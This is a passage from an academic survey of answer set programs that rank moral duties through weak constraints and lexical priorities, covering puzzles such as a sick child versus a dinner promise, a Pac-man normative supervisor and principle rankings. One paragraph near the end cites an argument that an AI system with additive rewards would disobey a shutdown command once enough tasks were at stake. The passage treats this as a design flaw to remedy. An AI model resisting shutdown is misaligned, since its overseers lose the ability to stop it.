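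The constraint discards the world in which he doesn't join, so {join} is the only answer set. The constraint for a duty to join, `:- not join.`, would give the same result. This rule makes a permitted act obligatory whenever the program determines whether the agent does it.

The translation handles optional acts even worse. If the student may join and may also refrain, it gives `:- -join.` and `:- join.`, which together leave no answer set, so a harmless option looks like a dilemma. If the programmer removes the two 1s from the choice rule, one answer set remains, in which the student neither joins nor refrains.

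An act is permitted if it occurs in at least one acceptable world, so permission depends on all the acceptable worlds together. A constraint, however, is checked against one world at a time. Suppose there are two acceptable worlds, one in which the student joins and one in which he doesn't. He is permitted to join, but if another rule removes the first world, he no longer is, although the second world is unchanged. A constraint checked against the second world gives the same result in both cases, so it cannot express the difference.

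Gupta and colleagues say that modeling a deontic theory requires modeling only one accessible world, so they might reply that `:- -p.` describes a world that makes the permission true. This could work for one permission. But modeling a student who may join and may refrain takes two such worlds, and every constraint in a program applies to all its answer sets.

A better reply is that many permissions are exemptions from a duty. In the car example, Jones may return the car with a low battery if the battery needs replacing anyway, so the program makes the duty about the charge conditional. In one story the charge falls from 200 to 150, Jones isn't broke, and the program accepts the return because the battery is due for replacement. This works inside a single world because the permission only switches off a constraint. But another constraint may still forbid the act, and an exemption has no effect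 where there was no duty.

Soldà and colleagues also represent permission as a statement inside the answer set. For them, permission to park means that parking is explicitly *not* forbidden, which is stronger than having no evidence of a ban. McCarthy draws the same distinction in his railway crossing example. Soldà and colleagues' representation records permissions that somebody has granted, but doesn't check whether an acceptable world contains the act. That check requires looking across the answer sets, as brave consequence does. LPNMR's programme also describes an extension of answer set programming with quantifiers over answer sets, which lets a program itself require that some answer set contain the act.

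### Ganascia's proposed guarantee

One might try to rule out programs with no answer set in advance, since the lack of one is so hard to interpret. Ganascia suggested in 2007 that an acceptable system of ethical rules should always leave at least one decision, and proposed *local stratification*, which might ensure this. A program is locally stratified if every atom can be given a level so that the conclusion of each rule is at least as high as its plain conditions and strictly higher than any atom after "not". This rules out both even and odd loops, since an atom in such a loop would have to be higher than itself.

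A locally stratified program has exactly one stable model, which is a stronger guarantee than Ganascia needs. Requiring local stratification excludes the pair `tea :- not coffee.` and `coffee :- not tea.`, so it removes harmless options along with dilemmas. A stratified program can still represent the options by deriving, in its one answer set, that tea and coffee are both permitted. But it may also derive no permitted acts, as happened under the code of conduct in the medical case, so having an answer set doesn't guarantee a decision.

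A locally stratified program without constraints has exactly one stable model, but adding a constraint can leave it with none. This happens with the corrected rules from Ganascia's Kantian program when the host adopts the maxim of lying. The rules are locally stratified because whom one can't trust depends on who lies, whom one can trust depends on whom one can't, and the ideal world depends on whom one can trust. Their only stable model is a world without trust. Ganascia's constraint `:- not ideal_world.` rules out that model, so the program has no answer set.

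He offers local stratification only as an example of a suitable condition, and a weaker one would suit his aim better. A finite program without strong negation or constraints has at least one answer set if no atom depends on itself through an odd number of "not"s. Atoms may still depend on themselves through an even number, so an agent can still have several options. But a strict constraint is shorthand for a rule whose atom depends on itself through an odd number of "not"s, so a programmer who writes duties as strict constraints loses this guarantee too.

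## A dinner promise and a sick child: ranking duties with weak constraints

If a programmer writes a duty as a weak constraint, an answer set that breaches it receives a penalty but isn't eliminated. When two duties clash, there are still answer sets to choose from, and the programmer can decide which breach has the larger penalty. Hatschka and colleagues built a general method on this idea, which Hatschka (2022) had already worked out in a master's thesis, *Representing Normative Reasoning in Answer Set Programming Using Weak Constraints*, with complete programs for a dozen puzzles about duty.

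In one of the puzzles, a woman has promised to meet a friend for dinner, but her child suddenly needs to go to hospital and she can't do both. Hatschka and colleagues call this Plato's dilemma, although Plato's own example was the borrowed weapon. Almost everyone agrees that the child comes first, so the puzzle is a good test of whether a program finds the accepted answer.

### Guessing duties and discarding the incoherent guesses

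All their programs share a set of rules that they call the *common core*. `O(X)` means that an act is obligatory, `F(X)` that it is forbidden, and `Do(X)` that the agent does it. Without the bookkeeping for events and for what is possible, the core amounts to this:

```
O(X)  | -O(X)  :- act(X).
F(X)  | -F(X)  :- act(X).
Do(X) | -Do(X) :- act(X).
:- O(X), F(X).
:- O(X), -Do(X).
:- F(X), Do(X).
:~ O(X). [1:1]
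:~ F(X). [1:1]
```

The first three rules generate eight combinations for each act, according to whether it is obligatory, whether it is forbidden and whether the agent does it. The strict constraints discard four of them, because no act may be both obligatory and forbidden, and the agent must do what is obligatory and refrain from what is forbidden. This leaves an obligatory act that she does, a forbidden act that she doesn't do, and an act with neither status, which she may do or leave undone.

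The last two lines are weak constraints in DLV's notation. They charge 1 at the lowest level for every obligation and every prohibition, so an obligation appears in an optimal answer set only if something at a higher level calls for it. A duty to do `a` supplies that reason:

```
:~ -O(a). [w:l]
```

This adds a penalty of w at level l to any answer set in which `a` is not obligatory, even if the agent does `a`. For a duty to refrain, the programmer writes `-F(a)` instead.

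### The child and the dinner

The program for the sick child adds these lines to the core:

```
act(help). act(meet).
Happens(emergency).
:- Do(help), Do(meet).
:~ -O(help), Happens(emergency). [1:3]
:~ -O(meet). [1:2]
```

Each of the two acts has four coherent states, which makes sixteen combinations. In four of them the woman both helps her child and meets her friend, and the strict constraint discards those. Twelve candidates remain:

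| Obligatory | Forbidden | What she does | Level 3 | Level 2 | Level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| helping | nothing | helps | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| helping | dinner | helps | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| dinner | nothing | goes to dinner | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| dinner | helping | goes to dinner | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| neither (eight candidates) | varies | varies | 1 | 1 | 0 to 2 |

Level 3 eliminates every candidate in which helping isn't obligatory, including one in which she takes the child to hospital without having a duty to. The two remaining candidates tie at level 2 because the dinner isn't obligatory in either. Level 1 then eliminates the candidate that forbids the dinner, since no rule gives a reason for that prohibition. In the single optimal answer set, helping is obligatory and she helps. If we delete the emergency, the constraint at level 3 no longer applies, and the dinner is obligatory in the only optimal answer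 set.

The verdict is right, but the answer set contains `-O(meet)`, which means that the woman is *not* obliged to meet her friend. Hatschka and colleagues describe her as violating her obligation to meet the friend, but nothing in the answer set represents this violation. The promise shows up only as the cost of 1 at level 2.

In the thesis, Hatschka counts an act as obligatory if and only if it is the optimal way to act under the given norms, and says that less important obligations are waived when they conflict with more important ones. This is close to Kant's view that only the stronger ground of obligation binds. The weak constraints express something like Ross's *prima facie* duties, and `O` marks what is obligatory once all of them have been weighed.

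A waived duty can still have consequences if the programmer provides for them. The method has a pattern for *contrary-to-duty obligations*, which arise because the agent has failed to do something else:

```
act(apologise).
:~ -Do(meet), -O(apologise). [1:2]
```

With these lines, the optimal answer set makes apologising obligatory. The duty to apologise depends on her not turning up, and doesn't require the answer set to contain a broken duty.

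### What happens to a duty that the agent ignores

The core discards any answer set in which the agent leaves an obligatory act undone, so no answer set can represent someone who breaches an obligation. The printed core does this with a possibility predicate. An act counts as "not possible" if the agent can't do it or has decided not to, and an act that is not possible cannot be obligatory.

Suppose the mother refuses to take her child to hospital, and the programmer records this as the fact `-Do(help).` Helping can no longer be obligatory, so every remaining candidate has a penalty of 1 at level 3. The penalties at level 2 then determine the optimal answer set, which makes it *obligatory to go to dinner*. That may be reasonable if her car has broken down and someone else is looking after the child, but the program gives the same result if she prefers to go to dinner.

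The thesis contains a starker case, which James Forrester devised as a puzzle for standard deontic logic. Smith ought not to kill Jones, but if he does, he ought to do it gently, and he is going to kill him. Hatschka reports one answer set. As intended, it makes killing gently obligatory, but it also contains `-F(kill)`, so killing Jones isn't forbidden.

Other systems still represent a duty when the agent breaches it. Hatschka discusses a framework from 2000 by Subrahmanian and colleagues in which an obligation can hold even if the agent doesn't fulfil it. But that framework satisfies as large a subset of the obligations as it can without ranking them, so it can't give caring for the child priority over the dinner promise. Kowalski and Satoh (2018) turn "she ought to do x" into "she does x or incurs a sanction" and then prefer some sanctions to others. The mother's best outcome would include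 the sanction for missing dinner.

An ordinary answer set program can both rank the duties and record the breach. If the programmer records the mother's duties and breaches with `ought` and `violated`, as in the earlier encoding of Sartre's student, and adds `:~ violated(help). [1:3]` and `:~ violated(meet). [1:2]`, she helps her child, as in Hatschka's program, and the answer set contains both duties and the broken promise.

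### Two duties at the same level

Sartre's student has two duties that nobody has ranked, so the natural thing is to put them at the same level:

```
act(join). act(stay).
:- Do(join), Do(stay).
:~ -O(join). [1:2]
:~ -O(stay). [1:2]
```

The twelve candidates have the same form as before, but the costs are different:

| Obligatory | Forbidden | Level 2 | Level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| joining | nothing | 1 | 1 |
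| joining | staying | 1 | 2 |
| staying | nothing | 1 | 1 |
| staying | joining | 1 | 2 |
| neither (eight candidates) | varies | 2 | 0 to 2 |

Two answer sets are optimal. In one, joining is obligatory and the student joins; in the other, staying is obligatory and he stays. Gupta and colleagues' translation, which encodes the same two duties as strict constraints, had no answer set.

In a different case, which the thesis calls Sartre's dilemma, someone has promised Mary to meet her and has promised another friend not to meet her. The program has `:~ -O(m).` and `:~ -F(m).` at level 2, and it too has two optimal answer sets. Hatschka welcomes this result because there is no reason to prefer either promise.

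In the thesis, answer sets are "ethically optimal" ways of handling a situation, and the agent may choose among them. So although one set in the pair contains an obligation to meet Mary, Hatschka would say that no such obligation has been derived, because the agent could have picked the other set. This is the options reading, and it matches the disjunctive account of the student.

Neither set contains a conflict. Each has one obligation, which the agent fulfils, and a statement that the other act isn't obligatory. Only by comparing the two sets, or by looking at the cost, can we see that the duties clash. The cost turns out to matter more than it seems, because the method encodes a *disjunctive* duty, such as a duty to join or stay, as a single constraint:

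```
:~ -O(join), -O(stay). [1:2]
```

This constraint adds a penalty of 1 only if neither act is obligatory. If it replaces the two separate duties, the optimal answer sets are the same two sets, but their penalty at level 2 is 0 instead of 1. The results for a student with two conflicting duties and for one who just had to do one or the other therefore differ only in this penalty, which the solver reports alongside the answer sets. Passing the sets to another program without their penalties loses the distinction.

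A free choice produces different answer sets from a conflict. If the student has no duty, neither `O(join)` nor `O(stay)` appears in any optimal answer set. This is an advantage over the programs that used default rules or a choice rule alone, where the two cases could have identical answer sets.

Both the paper and the thesis say that the method transfers easily to other solvers. In clingo, however, the student's two constraints need distinguishing terms, as in `[1@2,join]` and `[1@2,stay]`. Without them, clingo counts the two violations as one, and there are optimal answer sets in which he joins, stays, or does neither. The two constraints at level 1 also need distinguishing terms.

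### Computing the levels from a list of preferences

With two duties it is easy to assign levels by hand. For longer lists, Hatschka and colleagues compute them from a graph. Each duty is a point, and an arrow runs from a duty to every duty that it outranks. The graph must not contain a circle. The levels then come from a simple procedure:

1. Find every duty with no outgoing arrow, so that it outranks nothing, and give it level 2.
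2. Remove those duties from the graph.
3. Give the duties that now have no outgoing arrow level 3, remove them, and continue upwards.

For the mother, the hospital outranks the dinner, so the dinner gets level 2 and the hospital level 3.

Suppose there are three duties, O1 outranks O2, and nobody has compared O3 with either of them. O2 and O3 outrank nothing, so both get level 2. O1 gets level 3, which also places it above O3. If O1 and O3 clash, the program follows O1, even though the programmer never chose to rank it above O3.

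This can produce a badly wrong ranking. Let O1 be the dinner promise, O2 a duty to answer a letter, and O3 the duty to take the child to hospital. If the only stated priority is that the dinner matters more than the letter, the dinner gets level 3 and the hospital gets level 2. In the optimal answer set, the mother then goes to dinner.

A further preference can also change how a duty ranks against one that the preference doesn't mention. Suppose O2 and O3 are both at level 2 and therefore count equally. If the programmer adds a fourth duty and specifies that O2 outranks it, the new duty takes level 2 and O2 rises to level 3, where it defeats O3.

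Hatschka and colleagues would reply that, in their method, the programmer lists the incompatible acts before ranking anything. A careful programmer would notice that the hospital and the dinner clash, and would rank them. This reply resolves the example but not the general worry, since it assumes the programmer can foresee every conflict.

Hatschka's own larger example shows how hard this is. The thesis checks eight rules for a driver in pairs for conflicts. Under the resulting preferences, making way for an ambulance is at level 4, stopping at a red light and giving first aid are at level 3, and the other five rules are at level 2. "Cause no damage" is among those five because the thesis lists no conflict that involves it.

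Conflicts that the list misses are easy to imagine. On an icy road, braking at a red light may send the car into another vehicle. If we add the rule `Do(damage) :- Do(stop).` and the light is red, the car stops and causes the damage, because stopping is at level 3 and avoiding damage is only at level 2. A similar problem arose with Broersen and colleagues' self-driving car, which stopped at a red light and was hit by a truck. The ranking would also justify any damage, however serious, caused by making way for the ambulance. The program gave sensible results in all three situations that Hatschka tested in this example, but none contained a conflict that the list had missed.

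### Weights within a level

A duty at a higher level outweighs any number of duties at a lower level. When a duty should outweigh another but not an unlimited number of them, the method puts them at the same level and gives them different weights. If o1, o2 and o3 are compatible with one another and together matter as much as a rival duty o, each of the three gets weight k and o gets 3k.

Suppose the mother has promised several friends that she will come to the same dinner. Her duty to each friend has weight 1, and her duty to take the child to hospital has weight 3 at the same priority level. With two friends, missing dinner carries a penalty of 2 and neglecting the child a penalty of 3, so she goes to the hospital. With four friends, the penalty for missing dinner rises to 4, so she goes to dinner. If the hospital duty is one level higher, she takes the child to hospital however many friends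 are expecting her.

Most people would not want the number of friends to decide this case, so they would use priority levels. Summing suits other cases, such as a choice between warning one neighbour and warning five about the same danger. But the mother may have made four promises or one promise to a group, and with summing, a programmer who writes the invitation as one duty gets a different verdict from one who writes it as four.

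With three friends the penalties are equal, and the method is supposed to treat the two sides as equally good. But the two constraints at level 1 break the tie in favour of the hospital, for a reason unrelated to the child. Going to dinner makes three acts obligatory, for a penalty of 3 at that level, while going to hospital makes one act obligatory, for a penalty of 1.

The same thing happens in an example from the thesis. Three duties have weights 3, 2 and 1 at level 2, and the heaviest is incompatible with the other two. Hatschka says the program has two optimal combinations, one with the heaviest duty and one with the two lighter ones, since each violates duties whose weights add up to 3. But he adds these lines to the common core, which adds a level 1 penalty of 1 for the single obligation and 2 for the pair. By his own definition of an optimal answer set, only the combination with the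 heaviest duty is optimal.

This side effect can decide a serious question. Return to the student's two equal duties and add a rule that if he leaves, he ought to write to his mother:

```
act(write).
:~ Do(join), -O(write). [1:2]
```

Joining and staying still each incur a penalty of 1 at level 2. At level 1, however, joining now incurs a penalty of 2, because it makes both joining and writing obligatory, while staying incurs a penalty of 1. He therefore stays in every optimal answer set, so a rule meant to soften his departure has made it impermissible.

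The level 1 constraints exist only to remove obligations that no norm supports, so the remedy is to charge for those alone:

```
:~ O(X), not supported(X). [1:1]
```

The programmer then needs rules defining when an obligation has support, such as a rule that writing has support if the student joins. With a similar change to the constraint for prohibitions, both options become optimal again.

### Duties that nobody can compare

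Hatschka and colleagues point out that their approach uses weights and levels, which make all duties comparable, but some systems of norms may need optimal solutions that are inherently incomparable. They add that they did not run into this problem in their own examples.

A better procedure for computing the levels wouldn't remove the limit, because some patterns of preference can't be expressed by any choice of weights and levels. Suppose again that O1 outranks O2, and that O3 is neither better than, worse than, nor equal to either. The conflict between O1 and O3 stays open only if violating either one carries the same penalty, and the same is true of O2 and O3. But then O1 and O2 must also carry the same penalty, which contradicts the preference for O1 over O2.

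The student's case may well fit it. The method can leave his choice open only by giving the two duties equal levels, but equality is a strong claim. If his mother and his country had exactly equal claims on him, any small consideration would decide between them. Suppose a neighbour has asked him to carry a letter to London, which he can do only if he leaves. If this errand is added as a third duty, even at a lower level than the other two, the only optimal answer set is the one in which he joins. It seems absurd that a neighbour's letter should decide whether he abandons his mother. Someone who finds it absurd probably thinks that the two duties were never equal and that no common scale measures them both.

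As an alternative, Hatschka and colleagues mention *asprin*, a system that extends the solver clasp. It lets the programmer define when one answer set is preferable to another, and the definition may leave two answer sets unranked. An answer set is then optimal if no other is preferable to it. For duties, one could define answer set A as preferable to B if A fulfils some duty that B breaches, and every duty that only B fulfils is outranked by a duty that only A fulfils.

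Under this definition, the student's choice stays open when the neighbour's letter arrives. Staying fulfils the duty to his mother, and neither joining nor carrying a letter outranks that duty, so leaving isn't preferable. Staying isn't preferable either, because it breaches the duty to join and nothing he fulfils by staying outranks that. The definition also helps the programmer who ranked the dinner above the letter but forgot about the child. The mother's program would have two optimal answer sets, one with the dinner and one with the hospital, so the programmer could see that a preference was missing.

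That would be an improvement, but the two optimal answer sets still wouldn't show whether the duties are equal, whether they are incomparable, or whether nobody compared them. Hatschka and colleagues leave the use of asprin to future work.

### Ghosts that Pac-man must not eat

Hatschka and colleagues tested the method on something larger than a puzzle, the video game Pac-man. The player moves through a maze and eats pellets while two ghosts chase him. Eating a larger pellet scares the ghosts for a while, and he can then eat them for extra points. Neufeld and colleagues (2021) had added "ethical" rules to the game. *Vegan* Pac-man may not eat either ghost, and *vegetarian* Pac-man may eat the orange ghost but not the blue one.

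The player is a program trained by reinforcement learning, which means that it learns from its scores. Before each move, a *normative supervisor* gives it the moves that comply with the rules, or the least bad ones if none complies, and the player picks the one with the highest expected score. Neufeld and colleagues wrote their supervisor in defeasible deontic logic, a logic of duties with exceptions. Hatschka replaced it with an answer set program in DLV. The supervisor needs several optimal answer sets because passing on only one of two moves that the rules rank equally might force the player to take the lower-scoring one.

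They trained the player on 250 games and tested it on 1,000. These are their results beside those that Neufeld and colleagues had published:

| Rules and supervisor | Games won | Average score | Blue ghosts eaten per game | Orange ghosts eaten per game | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegan, Neufeld and colleagues | 90.7% | 1,209.86 | 0.023 | 0.020 | 10.1 s |
| Vegan, weak constraints | 91.2% | 1,217 | 0.013 | 0.018 | 6.7 s |
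| Vegetarian, Neufeld and colleagues | 94.0% | 1,413.80 | 0.010 | 0.790 | 9.8 s |
| Vegetarian, weak constraints | 90.6% | 1,366 | 0.001 | 0.788 | 6.5 s |

Over 1,000 games, the vegetarian player ate one blue ghost with the new supervisor and about ten with the old one. That difference is probably real. The vegan player ate 31 ghosts with the new supervisor and 43 with the old one, which could be chance, as could the half-point difference in games won. The drop in the vegetarian's wins from 94% to 90.6% is harder to attribute to chance. Hatschka suggests that the player runs into the dangerous orange ghost and loses rather than eating the scared blue one. If so, the supervisor did what its rules required, and the player lost a few more games in every hundred as a result.

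The new supervisor was also faster, though that is little evidence that the rankings are right. Vegan and vegetarian Pac-man have only one kind of duty, not to eat certain ghosts, so the levels rank moves by how likely they are to end in eating a ghost, rather than ranking rival duties. Moving towards an adjacent scared ghost is at level 4, moving towards one further away is at level 3, and standing still next to one is at level 2.

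A third set of rules, *weak vegan*, does contain duties that can conflict. Pac-man must not eat the blue ghost, must not eat the orange ghost unless he has already eaten a ghost, and must stop for one move after eating one. The duty about the blue ghost outranks the other two, so it gets level 3 and they get level 2. The player won 89.9% of the games and ate on average 0.002 blue and 0.043 orange ghosts per game. Hatschka and colleagues say they expected this result, but they had no earlier supervisor to compare it with. The averages don't show how often the duties conflicted or what the player did in those cases.

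In the experiment, writing out the rule "don't eat the blue ghost" in full takes 32 weak constraints, because the programmer has to cover every position from which a move could lead to eating the ghost. The Java software that connected the solver to the game failed on subtraction, so Hatschka used helper predicates and needed fewer constraints. In either version, the programmer needs to know the speed of the ghosts and the layout of the moves before writing any duties. The paper also notes that duties to maintain a state of affairs, such as keeping a child dry, are harder still, since an act that seems harmless now may lead to a breach later.

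## Life before truthfulness: ranking whole principles in strict order

The mother's program ranks the hospital above the dinner, two particular duties that happen to clash one evening. *Formal Raising* (Drechsler and Plump, 2026) instead ranks general principles, such as "protect life" and "don't lie", before anyone knows which cases will come up. It proposes that developers train AI systems with principles that a machine can check, and demonstrates the idea with a small reasoner written in C. The reasoner compares acts in almost the same way as weak constraints do, although it isn't an answer set program.

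### Counting broken principles

Each principle *i* has a priority π and a test v, which gives 1 if an act violates the principle and 0 if it doesn't. The number of violations that an act *a* commits at priority Π is:

$$V_{\Pi}(a) = \sum_{i:\ \pi_i = \Pi} v_i(a)$$

The program compares two acts as a solver compares answer sets when every weak constraint has a weight of 1. If Π* is the highest priority at which the counts differ, then:

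$$a \text{ is better than } b \iff V_{\Pi^*}(a) < V_{\Pi^*}(b)$$

The priorities only rank the principles, so a principle at 100 isn't twice as important as one at 50. The programmer chooses them directly, whereas Hatschka's method computes levels from a list of preferences.

The sample ranking puts protection of life at 100, followed by avoiding serious harm (90), respect for autonomy (70), non-manipulation (60), truthfulness (50), privacy (40) and keeping commitments (30). In the main example, an attacker asks where someone is. The honest answer endangers a life, which is a violation at 100, while the false answer violates truthfulness, at 50. The two answers first differ at 100, so the false answer is ranked as better.

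The same case as an answer set program looks like this:

```
1 {do(truth); do(lie)} 1.
breaks(truth,life).
breaks(lie,truthfulness).
rank(life,100).
rank(truthfulness,50).
violated(P) :- do(A), breaks(A,P).
:~ violated(P), rank(P,L). [1@L,P]
```

There are two answer sets. The one with `do(truth)` has a penalty of 1 at level 100, and the one with `do(lie)` has a penalty of 1 at level 50. Only the second is optimal, and it also contains `violated(truthfulness)`.

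Because each test gives only 0 or 1, the reasoner can't count how many people an act endangers. Suppose the honest answer would lead the attacker to five people, and the only lie considered would send him to a house with one person in it. Both answers break the principles about life and serious harm, so the program moves down to truthfulness and gives the honest answer. The answer set version can avoid this by adding the victim to the terms in brackets, as in the example of Ann and Bob.

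### Recorded violations and built-in exceptions

A programmer could instead write the exception into the rule, as in "don't lie unless the truth would endanger a life." The program would still prefer the lie to the truth, but the lie would no longer break the rule. Drechsler and Plump avoid such exceptions, which hide the conflict. With two independent principles, the program can report that lying was the better act and that it still violated truthfulness.

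The difference can also change which acts the program permits. Suppose the person can refuse to answer without endangering anyone. If the program records the lie as a violation, refusing is better because it breaks no principle. With the built-in exception, the lie breaks no principle either, so the two acts tie and the program permits an unnecessary lie. The programmer could limit the exception to lies that are the only way to protect a life, but the rule would then have to compare the available acts, which the ranking already does.

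Counting every overridden rule as broken can also give the wrong result. Parent (2026), in *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics (Extended Version)*, discusses John Horty's example about table manners. You should not eat with your fingers, but if someone serves you asparagus, you should. A lexical ranking counts eating asparagus with your fingers as a breach of the general rule, so it ranks this situation below one in which you eat something else with a fork. If your duties are whatever holds in the best situations, then nobody ought to serve you asparagus. Parent therefore adopts a method in which a general rule doesn't count as broken when you follow a more specific rule that overrides it, which makes the two meals equally good.

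This suggests a test that compares an evening on which an attacker asks and the person lies with an evening on which nobody asks. If the person's own conduct was worse on the first evening, the lie was a real breach and the program should record it. If it wasn't, the duty of truthfulness didn't apply to attackers, as Constant believed, and the exception belongs in the rule. Both encodings select the lie, but a programmer who picks one takes a side on whether it was a breach.

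The opposite mistake is to drop a general rule altogether because it has an exception. Parent calls this the *drowning effect* and points out that nobody can then check whether an agent has complied with the rule. Hatschka's program for the mother has a similar problem because its answer set doesn't record her broken promise.

### Hard rules and ties

Drechsler and Plump also allow *hard* properties, such as non-discrimination. An act that violates a hard property loses to any act that doesn't. In their example, a discriminatory act loses even though it avoids a minor inconvenience, a result that is easy to accept. But the code checks hard properties before any priorities, so the discriminatory act would also lose if it were the only way to save someone's life.

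Despite the name, a hard rule doesn't work like a strict constraint. If every available act breaks a hard rule, the printed code goes on to compare the acts by priority and still ranks them. The paper adds that the framework reports the lack of an admissible act. In the answer set program, a weak constraint above all the other levels has the same effect:

```
:~ violated(P), hard(P). [1@101]
```

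The brackets leave out P on purpose, so that breaking two hard rules adds the same penalty as breaking one. This matches the C code, which checks only whether an act breaks any hard rule. A strict constraint would leave no answer set here, and so no advice about which breach is less bad.

The program can also fail to rank two acts. The paper calls a case *underdetermined* if the acts have identical violations at every level, and describes such acts as satisfying exactly the same properties. The code, however, compares only *how many* principles each act breaks at a level. In the sample ranking this makes no difference, because no two principles share a priority. It matters once an institution gives, say, truthfulness and privacy the same rank. Suppose an employer asks a doctor about a patient's illness, and she has to say something:

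| Choice | What each act breaks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tea or coffee | nothing | tie |
| Which child Sophie saves | protection of life, either way | tie |
| The doctor's answer | privacy if she is honest, truthfulness if she lies | tie |

Only the choice of drink is a free choice in the ordinary sense. Drechsler and Plump rightly object to hiding a tie behind an arbitrary rule, and suggest that a higher layer of the system could ask a human, add further principles or decide by some non-ethical aim. Speed or cost is a fine way to choose between drinks, but a poor way to decide whether a doctor lies or betrays a patient. The program should therefore report the broken principles along with the tie. The answer set version already does this, since its optimal answer sets contain the `violated` atoms.

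### Ranking moral theories instead

A programmer can rank whole principles instead of values like life and privacy. In *Ethical Judgment of Agents' Behaviors in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier, 2016), an agent has moral rules, such as "don't lie", and a separate ordered list of *ethical principles*, which are tests of whether an act is right given those rules and the agent's desires.

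In one version of Constant's case, the killer also threatens the host. The host can tell the truth, lie or refuse to answer. His moral rules are to prevent murders and not to lie, and he wants to avoid trouble. He ranks the doctrine of double effect first, then "avoid what a moral rule forbids", then "do what a moral rule or a desire supports".

| Act | Double effect | Avoids what is forbidden | Has some support |
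|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the truth | yes | no | yes |
| Lie | no | no | yes |
| Refuse | yes | yes | yes |

Telling the truth and refusing to answer tie on double effect, and the next principle favours refusing. If the host had to answer, he would have to tell the truth under this ranking and betray his friend, whereas Drechsler and Plump's ranking selects the lie. The paper does not derive the entries in the table, and it is surprising that telling the truth passes double effect even though it leads to a murder.

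Cointe and colleagues point out that the result depends on a lexicographic tie-break. Without it, telling the truth and refusing are equally right, which they call a dilemma. It isn't a moral dilemma in the philosophers' sense, because refusing breaks neither of the host's moral rules. The tie arises because the judgment uses only the top principle.

Their answer set program, which is about Robin Hood, has no such tie-break. With shorter names, the judgment rules are:

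```
beaten(P) :- approves(P,A), above(Q,P), approves(Q,B).
right(A)  :- approves(P,A), not beaten(P).
```

An act is right if it satisfies the highest-ranked principle that any act satisfies. Robin's top principle requires an act to be moral, possible and desired. He wants to court Marian or rob the rich, but the only moral act open to him is giving to Paul, who is poor, so no act meets all three conditions. Giving to Paul satisfies the next principle, so the program selects it. One answer set contains the verdicts on all the acts, as in the medical program by Berreby and colleagues.

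If we apply these two rules to Constant's case, they approve both telling the truth and refusing. Weak constraints supply the missing tie-break:

```
1 {do(A) : act(A)} 1.
:~ do(A), rank(P,L), not approves(P,A). [1@L,P]
```

With the host's principles at levels 3, 2 and 1, lying gets a penalty of 1 at both level 3 and level 2, telling the truth gets a penalty of 1 at level 2, and refusing gets no penalty.

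Robin also uses the model to judge other people. Little John has given money to Peter, whom Robin doesn't consider poor, so Robin judges him unethical. Little John believes that Peter is poor and Paul is rich, and when the program uses his beliefs instead of Robin's, the verdict is that he acted ethically. The order of the principles is the same in both judgments, so the different verdicts come from the different beliefs.

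### Weighing the facts instead of the principles

Baldi, D'Asaro and colleagues do not rank principles in advance in *Weighted Assumption Based Argumentation to reason about ethical principles and actions* (2025). Their system, which runs in the solver clingo, treats each principle as an assumption that an argument can attack, and puts weights only on facts. Their example is a care robot whose patient refuses her medication. Respecting her autonomy supports withholding it, while acting for her benefit supports giving it. The risk to her health is 7 out of 10, and the strength of her refusal is 9.

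The program finds two *stable extensions*, one that respects autonomy and one that benefits the patient. A stable extension is a set of assumptions that don't attack each other but do attack every assumption outside the set. The user can also set an *inconsistency budget*, the greatest weight of attack she is willing to ignore. With a budget of 7 or more, the program finds a third extension that contains both principles and supports both giving the medication and withholding it. Ignoring both attacks takes a budget of 7 rather than 14, because the program counts only the heaviest attack. The same budget would cover ten attacks of weight 7, whereas weak constraints would add up their weights.

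Baldi and colleagues leave the choice to a human. They note that withholding has a weight of 9 and giving a weight of 7, so the system slightly favours withholding, and the operator may overrule it. They state no rule for equal weights.

This recommendation still relies on an exchange rate between the principles, because it compares the strength of a refusal with the size of a risk point for point. A risk of 10 would reverse it. Drechsler and Plump's sample ranking has no exchange rate and leads to the opposite recommendation. It places avoiding serious harm at 90 and autonomy at 70, so if the patient would suffer serious harm without the drug, the robot should give it to her however firmly she refuses. That is hard to accept if she is a competent adult.

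### Why anyone would want a strict order

John Rawls introduced the term "lexical priority" for a way of ordering principles of justice. Whitfield, in *The Priority of Liberty*, quotes him as saying that such an ordering "avoids, then, having to balance principles at all", since a later principle comes into play only when the earlier ones are fully met or don't apply. Under such an ordering, nobody has to say how many lies are as bad as a death. The program's decisions are also easy to explain. In the attacker's case, the reason is that the acts first differ at priority 100. An institution that disagrees can change one number in the table without changing the rest of the program.

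Weights are the obvious alternative to a strict order. *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (2026) gives larger weights to higher-priority norms when counting violations. But several minor violations can then wrongly outweigh a serious one, as when four dinner promises outweighed the sick child. If Drechsler and Plump's priorities were weights, a lie that also disclosed something private and broke a commitment would have a penalty of 50 + 40 + 30 = 120. Endangering the victim would have a penalty of 100, so the program would do that rather than lie.

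If the number of lesser violations has no limit, enough of them will outweigh a more serious one, however large its weight. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, make this argument about an AI system that ought to shut down on command. Suppose obeying is worth 100 points and each task the system could finish by disobeying is worth 40. Two tasks don't outweigh obedience, but three do. An infinite reward for obeying doesn't work either, because infinity plus a well-done task is no more than infinity plus a botched one, so the rewards would no longer distinguish good work from bad. Ranking obedience first and using the tasks only to break ties solves both problems.

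Some moral judgments also seem to have this form. Smith's *How to Model Lexical Priority* discusses the view that it is wrong to kill an innocent person to spare any number of people a mild headache. Judith Thomson called this view obviously true, but Alastair Norcross has argued against it.

### Small breaches and small risks

A strict order wrongly treats every pair of principles like lives and headaches, so that no number of violations of the lower principle can outweigh one violation of the higher. The sample ranking puts truthfulness above privacy. Suppose a thief asks a clinic's receptionist for the password to 10,000 patients' records, and she has to reply. A false password breaks truthfulness, and the real one breaks privacy. Unless the programmer also counts the theft as serious harm, under this ranking she should give the real password, however many patients are affected.

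Drechsler and Plump concede that a total order may be too rigid and mention thresholds, partial orders and priorities that vary with context. A threshold that placed "don't expose more than 1,000 records" above truthfulness would make it right to lie to protect 1,001 records but wrong to lie to protect 1,000. It seems better to give up the strict order between truthfulness and privacy by putting them on the same level with different weights, and to reserve separate levels for pairs like lives and headaches.

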